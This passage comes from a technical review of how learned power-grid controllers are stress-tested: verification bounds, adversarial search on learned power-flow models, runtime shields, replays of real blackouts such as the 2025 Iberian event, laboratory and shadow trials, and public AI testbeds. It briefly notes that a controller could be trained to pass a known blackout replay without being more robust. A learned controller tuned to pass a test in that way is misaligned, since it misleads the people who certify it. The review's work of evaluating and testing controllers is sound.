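| Voltage, worst-case training | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Generator power, ordinary training | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Generator power, worst-case training | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the two columns. The bound of 53 times normal voltage means only that the verifier could not rule out such a value in the five minutes allowed, and the network may never predict it. Judged by tests alone, the network with ordinary training looks better, but the other network is the only one with a verified bound that is close to useful. Even that bound, 0.35 per unit, is a very large voltage error, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to fall further before widespread use. The guarantee also covers only demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal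 level.

None of these networks controls a grid over time. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use the same verifier for controllers that do. One method calculates a region that contains every state the system can reach and checks that it includes no failure. Another finds a barrier function, a quantity that has opposite signs at the starting states and the failures and never crosses zero while the controller is running.

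No published proof appears to cover a learned topology controller over a whole Grid2Op episode. Such a proof would be difficult because the controller's neural network may run 2,016 times in a week, with switching and a power-flow calculation after every decision. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the constraints that link one time step to the next.

The closest result may be *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025), which concerns networks that choose which lines to switch off. These networks have more than 10 million parameters, far more than the networks above. The method finds switching decisions that disconnect a lot of load, and it always found worse ones than random sampling did. It guarantees a lower bound on the worst case, which proves that the network can cause at least that much harm but doesn't rule out more.

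### Worst inputs to a learned power-flow model

A tester who replaces the simulator with a neural network to save time also has to ask where that network is wrong. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used an optimiser to find out. The model had about 7.5 million parameters and had trained on 48,600 solved cases of a 14-bus grid. Parker first maximised the difference between its prediction and the true solution,

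$$\max_x \; \left(y_{\text{NN},i}(x) - y_{\text{PF},i}(x)\right),$$

where $x$ contains the generators' power and voltage settings and $i$ is the quantity of interest. (He also minimised the difference, to find errors in the other direction.) The errors reached 0.08 per unit in voltage and 3.7 per unit in reactive power.

He then looked for the smallest change to a training case that would hide a violation. A violation counted as hidden if the network predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 per unit, which is within limits, while the true voltage was 0.90 or less. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough, so a stress test that relied on this network would have recorded a pass.

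The optimiser succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. It only searches locally, so the 26 failures don't show that the model is accurate in those cases. Parker also kept the loads fixed and expects that varying them would produce worse errors. This kind of search can therefore show that a learned simulator is wrong, but not that it is right. The full equations are themselves a model of the real grid, and only measurements from that grid can check them.

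### Certificates for controllers under random disturbances

Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits how much any other controller could improve on the current one when power injections fluctuate at random. Let $J^u$ be the average cost under the current controller and $J^*$ the lowest average cost that any controller could achieve. On a large grid, nobody can calculate $J^*$. Chertkov therefore solves an easier problem, in which the controller has extra, fictitious power to act wherever there is noise. The cost of that problem, $J_{\text{low}}$, can't exceed $J^*$, so

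$$0 \le J^u - J^* \le J^u - J_{\text{low}}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the avoidable cost. The ideal controller in this comparison has no advance information about the disturbances, unlike the optimiser in interdiction research.

On a 118-bus grid that had just lost a large load, a simple generator controller came within 2.8% of the optimum when the noise was equal at every bus. When the noise was uneven, the upper bound on its gap from the optimum was 39%. That bound fell to 1.2% after Chertkov lowered the penalty on control at generators with more noise and raised it at those with less, keeping total control authority the same. But changing the penalties also changes the problem, so the drop from 39% to 1.2% doesn't measure an improvement on the same task.

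Chertkov tested only conventional controllers, although the inequality also holds for learned ones. The inequality does not guarantee safety, because a controller can be close to optimal on a grid where even the best possible controller would often fail. On a 39-bus grid with twice the usual noise, the best of three controllers let the angle across some line pass 90 degrees, his threshold for a loss of synchrony, in about 9% of simulated runs. The values of $J_{\text{low}}$ are also estimates from simulation. In the hardest case the estimate was about 0.025, but he could guarantee only 0.0006 from a finite sample, a value he calls valid but useless.

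### The case for mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. He leads Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has three objections to testing. First, tests cover a tiny fraction of possible situations, and might miss a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Second, repairs are often patches that create new faults. For example, a rule against shutting down plants when demand is high could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Third, tests can't give quantitative guarantees about untested conditions.

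He proposes that experts write safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the requirements, and a separate program would check the proof.

His objection about coverage is right, especially for an adversarial search that finds nothing. His objection about patches is a good reason to repeat the whole test after every repair. But random testing gives a quantitative guarantee, as long as the model of disturbances is right. Dalrymple mentions nuclear safety standards that often require the chance of dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 30,000 simulated years without a dangerous failure, or about 11 million day-long episodes. At the speed assumed above, a thousand processors could run these in nine hours.

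The harder problem is that such a small number means little unless the model of disturbances is extremely accurate. In the earlier example of two lines and one storm, allowing for the storm made the failure rate 90 times higher, with no change to the controller.

A proof has the same problem, since it also starts from a model of the grid and its disturbances. If that model treats the two outages as independent, a proven limit on the failure rate could be wrong by the same factor of 90. Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only where real conditions match the model. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), therefore requires teams of people to audit these models.

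A proof covers every combination of events within the model, however rare. It also forces the experts to write down their assumptions where others can challenge them, whereas a simulator's assumptions may be hard to find in its code. In June 2025, the programme was still developing the mathematical languages it needs to describe complex systems and prove properties of them.

### Checking each action before it happens

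Dalrymple also wants operators to keep checking after deployment that the grid still matches the model. A runtime shield goes further by simulating each action the controller proposes and blocking any that would overload a line.

Malik (2026) used Grid2Op to test a shield that looks one step ahead, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The table gives averages over 20 episodes on a 14-bus grid. Each episode had a forced line outage and lasted at most 200 steps (about 17 hours).

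| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% of limit | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 85% of limit | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the simpler controller. But Malik describes it as enforcing the limits however poor the controller is, and an average peak of 114% shows that it did not. A shield can block a bad action without having a good one to replace it. The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but according to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with no action, which does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. The two-level controller needed the shield only once in four episodes, so most of its advantage probably came from something other than the shield.

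On a larger grid, the learned controller without a shield also survived all 200 steps, so that test was too easy to show whether the shield improves survival. Twenty episodes without a failure only rule out failure rates above 14%, by the exact form of the $3/n$ rule. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, since its text still contains an instruction to insert the figures.

Shields are still a useful complement to testing because they start from the current state of the grid. If a line outside the disturbance set fails, the shield can account for the loss at the next decision, provided the measurements show it. The shield needs an accurate simulator, however, and false readings can cause errors in both the shield and the controller. A shield that looks only one step ahead also misses actions that are harmless now but leave the grid unable to withstand the next outage. The tester should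 therefore run the adversary against the controller and shield together, and look especially for states in which every permitted action, including doing nothing, leads to an overload.

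## Checking stress tests against past blackouts

If an adversary and a runtime shield use the same simulator, both inherit its errors, so testers need past blackouts to check the simulator and the disturbance set. Testers can replay these blackouts, check whether the adversary rediscovers them, and compare their statistics with those of simulated blackouts.

### Replay, rediscovery and statistical matching

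In a replay, the tester rebuilds the blackout in a simulator and lets the learned controller act in place of the people and equipment that controlled the grid. This can show whether the controller would have prevented the blackout, but only if the simulator reproduces the blackout when the original control actions are repeated. The tester also has to separate causes from consequences. If a power plant disconnected because the voltage was too high, the simulator should disconnect it only if the voltage gets too high again. Otherwise, even a controller that kept the voltage normal would lose the plant at the recorded time.

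Hindsight can bias a replay of a past blackout. Engineers who know how the blackout ended can adjust uncertain model settings until the simulation ends the same way, and several wrong models may reproduce that outcome. The controller can also benefit from hindsight if its developers trained it on the blackout or gave it a control added because of the blackout.

Rediscovery tests whether the search can find a past blackout that was withheld from it. The tester builds the simulator and the disturbance set from what was known the day before the blackout, then checks whether the adversary finds a failure of the same kind. If it doesn't, the tester feeds in the real disturbances by hand. If the simulated grid then fails, the search missed a failure it could have found. If the simulator can't accept those disturbances, or accepts them and the grid doesn't fail, the fault lies in the disturbance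 set or the simulator. The main risk is that someone who has read the investigation will unintentionally include the right disturbance. A loose definition of "the same kind" is nearly as bad, because among thousands of failures one will usually resemble the blackout.

Statistical matching compares many simulated blackouts with many recorded ones, for example by how much load they disconnected. It can show that a simulator produces large blackouts too rarely, but not that a particular controller would have prevented one. If engineers set the simulator's parameters using the same records, some of the agreement between simulated and recorded blackouts comes from that fitting.

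### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes it in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected operators. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

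The times below come from the panel's two sets of slides, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report. The last row comes from an unofficial translation of the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

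| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage in Spain begins to vary noticeably |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 hertz, mainly within Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates at about 0.2 hertz between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
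| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and its frequency falls |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage reaches zero |

Synchronism means all the generators on a connected grid turn in step. Once the Iberian machines fell out of step with the others, protective equipment separated the two grids.

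#### How high voltage spread

Reactive power links these events. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and a lightly loaded line produces more than it consumes. To stop the oscillations, the Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports and reconnected lines. ENTSO-E judged that these steps worked but also raised the voltage, though not beyond operating limits, because they left more lines in service with less power on them.

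Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the active power they delivered:

$$Q = kP.$$

For example, with $k = 0.2$ (an invented value), a plant delivering 500 megawatts absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power. It absorbs only 50 if it reduces its output to 250 megawatts, whatever the voltage is, and nothing if it disconnects. Power Magazine reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts just after 12:32, and that smaller ones accounted for another 208. The voltage rose and protection disconnected the first plants. With each disconnection, less reactive power was absorbed, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

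Operators couldn't see all of the high voltage. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Europe's usual upper limit of 420. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a paper on the event, places the overvoltage at collector substations, which gather the output of several plants and which transmission operators couldn't observe. Near Badajoz, the last reading before the plants disconnected was 434 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts.

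Several defences were too slow or did not work as planned. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power, but according to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Protection at some renewable plants tripped too early, and unmonitored rooftop solar panels also shut down.

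Automatic load shedding did start, but it responds to low frequency. Disconnecting customers makes up for missing generation, but it doesn't lower the voltage and can even raise it, because many loads absorb reactive power. A learned load-shedding controller whose reward depended only on frequency would also have failed to account for voltage.

#### Disagreement about the cause

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames generators, saying that some disconnected when they should not have and others did not follow the rules on voltage control. The operator also says its daily calculations assume that every plant meets its obligations.

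The Government of Spain (2025) describes several causes acting together and does not clear the operator, Red Eléctrica, of responsibility. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal plants to control voltage that day. One reported the evening before that it would be unavailable, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. The government attributes the shortage of voltage control to scheduling too few plants, to plants not doing what the rules required, or to both. ENTSO-E's panel also found no single cause, and its task did not include assigning liability.

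Before running a replay, a tester has to decide which events count as disturbances and which count as the controller's own decisions. A power plant that ignores the voltage rules is a disturbance to a controller that switches lines. If the controller also schedules plants the night before, the number of plants on standby is one of its decisions. In either case, a search that assumed every plant followed the voltage rules, as the operator's calculations did, would have excluded an important part of what happened.

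The panel's own simulations are a form of replay with conventional models. According to Power Magazine, they show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so any controller with those reserves could have avoided it. They also contradict the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia, meaning energy stored in rotating machines. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia, so a stress test designed around low inertia would have targeted the wrong weakness.

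### What one power flow per step could represent

Many tests of learned controllers use a simulator that solves one steady-state power flow per time step. This gives the voltages and flows once the grid has settled, but not how it reaches that state. Such a simulator could represent some of the steps in the Iberian blackout.

| Step | Could a steady-state power flow represent it? |
|---|---|
| Reconnected lines and lower exports raise the voltage | Yes, if it includes reactive power |
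| Power oscillates at 0.63 and 0.2 hertz | No |
| Plants reduce output and absorb less reactive power | Yes, if the model gives them a fixed power factor |
| Plants disconnect one after another on high voltage | Partly, with an added rule for tripping |
| Iberia loses synchronism | No |
| Frequency falls and load shedding starts | No |
| Voltage collapses | Only indirectly, when the solver finds no solution |

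The fixed power factor is easy to overlook because, in standard power-flow models, each generator holds its voltage at a set value until it reaches its reactive power limit. If a tester models the Spanish solar plants that way, they absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, and the simulation leaves out the feedback that caused the blackout.

To represent the chain of disconnections, a tester could extend the loop that Grid2Op uses for overloaded lines. After each power flow, the simulator would disconnect every plant whose voltage exceeded its limit and solve again until no more tripped. This would show that the cascade can happen, but not how long it takes. Real relays wait a set time before acting, so a brief voltage spike may disconnect one plant but not another. The tester would also need a model of the collector networks, since the first transformer tripped while the transmission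 side looked normal.

The sequence was also too fast for a controller with five-minute steps to respond, lasting just 84 seconds, from 12:32:00 to 12:33:24. A controller that acted every five minutes on the clock would have made its last decision at 12:30, when the oscillations had ended and voltage was within limits. It could have helped only by preparing, for example by opening lightly loaded lines to lower the voltage.

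The operators had reconnected lines because a more tightly connected grid damps oscillations. Opening lines would have reduced that damping, an effect the simulator leaves out. A controller trained without oscillations would learn that opening lines lowers voltage and has no effect on stability. It might then pass a replay of the voltage rise by opening lines, even though doing so would have brought the oscillations back.

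According to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, but the official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not count as violations either. An adversary that used this scale to measure how close the grid was to failure would have had no voltage signal to guide it until the blackout itself.

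### Three blackouts that needed other disturbances

The Iberian case is one kind of failure. Three other well-documented events required different disturbances, and none of them began with an overloaded line.

South Australia lost power on 28 September 2016, after tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), records six voltage dips in about two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts, because a protection setting limited how many dips their turbines would ride through in a short period. The link to the neighbouring state could not carry the replacement power and disconnected. A search could have found this failure only if its disturbance set included repeated short faults and its simulator modelled the protection setting. The market operator did not know about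 the setting beforehand, so a rediscovery test limited to what it knew then would have failed.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a line north of London. The protection cleared the fault normally, but an offshore wind farm and a gas plant both lost output, and many small generators disconnected. The losses came to nearly 1,900 megawatts, while the operator held reserves for about 1,000. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers, according to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). A stress test would have missed this blackout unless it included a line fault that also disconnects generators at several distant sites.

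In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold froze equipment at power plants and gas wells while demand for heating rose. The joint report by US federal regulators and NERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), puts average unavailable generation at 34,000 megawatts over two days. Operators ordered up to 20,000 megawatts of load shedding to keep the grid from collapsing. To find this extreme case of correlated outages, a search would have needed a single weather variable that both raises demand and disables many plants for days.

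| Event | Disturbance the search would have needed | What the simulator would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Several short faults in quick succession | Turbine protection that counts voltage dips |
| Great Britain, 2019 | A line fault that disconnects distant generators | Changing frequency and small generators' relays |
| Texas, 2021 | Cold that disables plants and raises demand for days | Fuel supply, weather and plant failures |
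| Iberia, 2025 | Fast output changes and plants that break voltage rules | Reactive power, collector networks and voltage relays |

In the Texas blackout, no sequence of switching actions could have supplied most of the missing power. A replay of that blackout would therefore have to score a controller on the avoidable part of the loss and on whether it prevented a complete collapse.

The four events are not a random sample. Overloaded lines helped spread the 2003 blackouts in North America and Italy, so the line-tripping rule in Grid2Op models a real mechanism. But testing a controller only with that rule does not cover the mechanisms in the table.

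### When the solver fails before the controller does

A simulator can also fail to produce a result. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a learned frequency controller on a 140-bus model of the north-eastern North American grid. A neural network proposes new generator outputs ten times a second. A safety filter checks each proposal and hands control to a conventional controller if it rejects one.

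Shamseldein removed the 20 lines with the highest flows, one at a time, and then the 20 largest generators.

| Equipment removed | Tests | Power flow found a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 20 | 1 |
| Generator | 20 | 20 |

In the other 19 line tests, the solver did not converge: its repeated corrections never settled on a set of voltages. The paper describes these cases both as voltage collapses that made the solver diverge and as a known artefact of this grid model. If the grid really would collapse, the controller may have failed 19 tests, or the outages may have been impossible to survive. If the solver was at fault, these runs did not test the controller. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations, so they don't show how well the controller performed.

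A single line test that produced a result is almost no evidence. Even if the line had been chosen at random, one success would only rule out failure rates above 95%. Shamseldein suggests using a continuation power flow, which starts from a case with a known solution and moves towards the difficult case in small steps. In many cases, this would show whether the difficult case has a solution. Until that is done, a tester should report unresolved cases separately, because counting them as failures could make the controller look worse than it is, and dropping them could make it look better.

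Another weakness of the 20 generator tests is that the simulation enforces a balance between generation and load at every step. Shamseldein acknowledges that this holds frequency near 60 hertz whichever controller is used. Frequency stayed at 60 hertz in every test that converged, under both the learned controller and the conventional one. Losing a large generator is dangerous because it upsets the balance between generation and load. Short time steps, a tenth of a second here, do not help if the simulator corrects the imbalance itself.

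Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, the lowest frequency in each episode averaged 59.407 hertz under either controller, while the rate of change stayed below 0.01 hertz per second. At that rate, a fall from 60 hertz would take at least 59 seconds, but each episode lasted only 40 seconds. Unless the episodes started below 60 hertz, one of the figures must be wrong.

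A successful replay of a past blackout might show only that the conventional fallback controller works. Shamseldein trained the learned controller on a grid with reduced inertia. With the original inertia restored, the safety filter rejected 99.9% of its proposals, so the conventional controller chose nearly all the actions. The same could happen in a replay, because a rebuilt historical grid will always differ from the one a controller trained on. The tester should record how many of the actions came from the learned controller.

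### Whether simulated blackouts have realistic sizes

Cascade simulators have been compared with historical records for longer than learned controllers have. One of the best known is OPA, a model in which demand grows over years, engineers reinforce lines that failed, and random outages sometimes develop into blackouts. In *Validating OPA with WECC Data*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2013) set the model's parameters using records from the western North American grid, then compared its blackout statistics with the historical ones.

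This tests conventional simulation, with no learned controller. It is also a limited test of the blackout mechanism, because OPA uses the linear approximation of power flow and does not model voltages. OPA could match the sizes of past blackouts and still be unable to produce the Iberian one, which was a voltage problem. Matching sizes helps estimate how often large blackouts happen on a similar grid, but a tester who wants to know how a controller fails needs the causes to match too.

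Comparing a simulator with the historical record has little statistical power for the largest blackouts, which matter most. Suppose a record of several decades contains four blackouts above a certain size. If these are independent events, any simulator that predicts an average of 1.1 to 10.2 such blackouts over the same period is consistent with the record at the 95% level, so two simulators could both fit the record even if their risk estimates differ by a factor of nine.

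Smaller events give a stricter check than large blackouts because there are more of them. The double outages that Dobson and colleagues counted are enough to reject a disturbance model that draws outages independently. The tester could also compare how many further outages follow each outage in the stress test and in the historical record.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with records of past blackouts. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by the IEEE working group on cascading failure, distinguishes benchmarking, which compares tools on shared test cases, from validation, which compares a tool with reality. Two programs that both leave out voltage relays may agree perfectly on a benchmark and still miss an overvoltage cascade.

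### How to replay a blackout with a learned controller

None of the controller experiments described so far replays a historical blackout or tests whether a search can find one that was withheld from it. The article from the University of Oldenburg opens with the Iberian blackout to explain why operators might need help from learned controllers, but it describes no test on that event. Grid companies have the data for such tests and may have run them internally.

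Limited access to data is a serious obstacle. The Spanish government's committee asked 67 companies and other parties about publishing the information they had sent. According to Government of Spain, one allowed it, six asked for confidentiality, three wanted to approve the content first, and 57 gave no express permission. The committee also had to correct the settings for some measurements. Analysts working for the Spanish utilities faced the same limits. INESC TEC (2025), a research institute in Porto, used its own proprietary models and noted that a fuller analysis would need information that only Red Eléctrica had. Another analysis, presented at the ICREPQ conference, used data from the utilities Endesa and Iberdrola and reports that public information would not have been enough.

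With the data, a replay of the Iberian case could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the causes that did not depend on the controller, such as demand, the planned output of each plant and the plant that was unavailable. Let the simulator calculate everything that followed from voltage or frequency.
2. Build many versions of the grid, since some protection settings are unknown. Adjust them using only measurements from before 12:32:57.
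3. Run each version with the operators' recorded actions. Keep those that predict the rest of the event reasonably well, for example the loss of about 727 megawatts near Badajoz some 19 seconds after the Granada trip.
4. Run the learned controller in the versions that remain, starting at 9:00, 12:00 and 12:30, with only the measurements and controls that it would really have had.
5. Repeat this with a simple rule that connects shunt reactors automatically when voltage passes a threshold.
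6. Run the controller on ordinary days too, to check that it doesn't prevent blackouts by cancelling exports or disconnecting customers whenever voltage varies.

Suppose that 60 of 100 versions reproduce the blackout, and that the learned controller prevents it in 45 of those. If the simple rule prevents it in 50, there is no reason to prefer the learned controller. The comparison would be realistic because the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. The score should also include the load lost in the remaining 15 versions and the latest starting time from which the controller could still succeed. A controller that must start at 9:00 to succeed needs hours to prepare, while one that can start at 12:30 might have prevented the event as it unfolded.

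The 45 out of 60 would measure how far the result depends on unknown details of this blackout, not the probability that the controller prevents the next one. If the controller succeeds in nearly all versions, the missing data hardly matter. If it succeeds in half, an investigator should try to find out which settings decide the outcome.

#### Withholding the event

In a rediscovery test for the Iberian blackout, a team would build the disturbance set only from incident reports, grid rules and equipment records available by 27 April 2025, the day before the blackout. Everyone in the field now knows how it happened, so choosing disturbances by a written procedure is safer than relying on expert judgement. A better test would use an unpublished incident that a grid operator chooses and reveals only after the search has ended.

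The team should first run the search against a model of the control rules in use at the time of the blackout. A learned controller might survive the same disturbances, in which case the search would not find the blackout even if it was working correctly. Once the search has found the blackout under the old rules, the team can run it against the learned controller.

The rule for what counts as a match also has to be set before the search begins. For the Iberian case, it could require at least three groups of plants to disconnect on high voltage, each disconnection raising the voltage at the next group, but the failure would not have to start in Granada. The score would record whether the search found such a failure, how many simulations it took, and where the failure ranked among the others, since no one would have noticed a match ranked 5,000th. Random sampling with the same number of simulations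 should be the baseline, because if it finds the event just as often, the adversary has added nothing.

### Preparing for the last blackout

One objection to checking stress tests against past blackouts is that engineers would prepare for the last blackout rather than the next. Large blackouts are rare, each has a different combination of causes, and grids change between them. A developer who knows that regulators will replay the Iberian case can train a controller to connect reactors at the first sign of high voltage. The controller will pass without being any better at surviving a cold spell or a lightning strike.

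Recent experience in Europe supports the objection. According to Power Magazine, the panel found the root causes in Iberia remarkably similar to those of an incident in south-east Europe in 2024. Investigators of that incident had already recommended new voltage indicators and better plans for voltage support, but the panel still had to amend both recommendations to cover fast rises in voltage.

The objection is hard to answer for replays. A replayed event works as a regression test, which checks that a known failure does not return, but it loses most of its value as evidence once developers have trained the controller on it.

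Rediscovery is less vulnerable because the event isn't used to design the test. It tests the procedure that chose the disturbances, so a failure to find the blackout is informative even if the same blackout never happens again. If the procedure can't represent the Iberian blackout because it assumes every plant obeys the voltage rules, that assumption is wrong for other plants and other rules too. Dropping it might also lead the search to failures that have not happened yet.

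Successes are much weaker evidence than failures. Suppose a procedure covers a share $q$ of all types of blackout, and each withheld event is an independent draw from those types. The procedure finds all four of four withheld events with probability $q^4$, so four successes show with 95% confidence only that $q$ is above 47%. Showing that it covers 90% would take 29 withheld events without a miss, far more than the number of well-documented large blackouts.

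Smaller incidents could supply the additional test cases needed. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, because these disconnections can reveal faulty protection settings before they contribute to a blackout. It also wants a standard procedure for saving a common model of the European grid immediately after a major event, and a permanent framework for sharing data. With those records, testers could set aside dozens of minor incidents for testing, most of them too obscure for anyone to have designed a controller around.

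## Tests in laboratories and control rooms

Engineers can find some of what a simulator leaves out by connecting a controller to real equipment in a laboratory, or by letting it advise operators before it controls anything. Incident records also show these gaps, but only after something has gone wrong on a real grid.

### Real equipment on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, some of the equipment is real and a computer simulates the rest of the grid. A test of a controller that adjusts a solar inverter works like this:

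1. The computer calculates the voltage at the point where the inverter would connect.
2. An amplifier applies that voltage to the real inverter.
3. Sensors measure the current that the inverter delivers, and the computer uses it to calculate the next voltage.
4. Meanwhile, the controller reads the measurements and sends commands to the inverter over a real data link.

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested an AI voltage controller this way before taking it into the field. In *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, an article from Sandia Lab News, the engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora explains that simulations capture the grid's dynamics but tend to miss communication problems. His team therefore checked whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late. (The article does not explain how the team trained the controller,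 so it may not be a learned controller in the sense used here.)

A short delay can matter a great deal. Suppose the voltage is 3% too high, and at every step the controller orders a correction equal to the whole error it measures. With current readings, the error disappears after one step. If the readings are one step old, the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - e_{t-1},$$

which gives 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0, 3 and so on without ever settling. A software simulator can include such a delay, but only if the tester knows about it. Once a laboratory has measured the real delays, the tester can add them to the disturbances that the adversary may choose.

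Hardware tests are slow because a real inverter can't run faster than real time. The 10,950 day-long episodes that take nine hours in software would take 30 years on one test bench. The bench is better suited to replaying failures that a search has already found. If each replay starts ten minutes before the failure, 100 of them take about 17 hours. Koren and colleagues split the work similarly between a fast driving simulator and a detailed one.

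### Advice without control

In shadow operation, the controller receives live measurements and proposes actions but does not carry them out. This exposes it, without risk to customers, to missing readings, maintenance work and operators' habits, which benchmark grids rarely include.

However, the grid responds to the operators' actions, not the controller's proposals. Suppose the controller proposes splitting a substation at noon, which would leave a line dangerously exposed at three o'clock. If the operators don't split it, the danger never arises, and at three the controller receives a grid state that its own action would have prevented. Someone has to simulate the afternoon to judge the proposal, so errors in the simulator can again affect the result. If operators see the proposals and sometimes follow them, the trial does test real consequences, but those of the operators and controller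 working together.

Shadow operation is also no faster than a hardware test. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 weeks has about a 0.5% chance of occurring in a year. By the $3/n$ rule, a year without failures shows only that the controller fails less than about once in 17 weeks, and only if someone has checked every proposal. A better use of the live data would be to copy the grid's state into a simulator every hour and start an adversarial search from there. The search would then start from real grid states, although the disturbances would still be simulated.

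### Public test programmes

Idaho National Laboratory has a test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, so it can test AI controls on full-size equipment without involving customers. Its Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) initiative began with a two-day workshop in 2025. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many vendors at the workshop acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. The programme is voluntary and covers both manipulated data and plausible but wrong recommendations. As of August 2025, its working groups had not yet developed the test procedures, and Huffman reports no results.

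The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two software testbeds. Companies upload an AI model to the first, Mjölnir, which attacks it and measures how easily it misbehaves or reveals private data. According to the department's announcement, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir will compare models directly to show which is most robust and by how much. This makes it the public programme closest to the adversarial tests of measurements described earlier. The announcement does not specify how large the attacks may be or whether a simulated grid responds to the model's mistakes.

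Stormbreaker, from July 2026, extends Mjölnir to language models and to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions or available tools, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario harder until the model fails.

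A limit discovery test of a grid controller might raise demand by 5% at a time. Like a stress split, it covers only conditions the tester chose in advance, so it can miss a particular controller's weak point. The Department has published no results with either announcement.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has a cyber range, an isolated copy of computers and networks that researchers can attack safely. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes a project there on AI tools that detect and counter cyberattacks on groups of small generators and batteries. The team is developing a procedure for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. As of February 2026, hardware-in-the-loop demonstrations were planned but had not yet taken place.

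Oxford's SAGEflex is part of Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple leads. It concerns multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers, each running a device such as a car charger or heat pump, learn to coordinate. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* attributes grid operators' reluctance to adopt the method to its lack of safety guarantees. The team plans a graded series of test problems and a software platform, which it wants to make work with the programme's "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks safety. It also wants to collect requirements to guide the gatekeeper's development. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs from 2026, both of them new control methods rather than stress tests: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices, and a learned controller that limits the power of data-centre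 processors to support the grid's frequency.

### Field trials and how much authority the systems had

The table includes advisers and automatic systems that do not use reinforcement learning, because few field reports of learned controllers give any detail.

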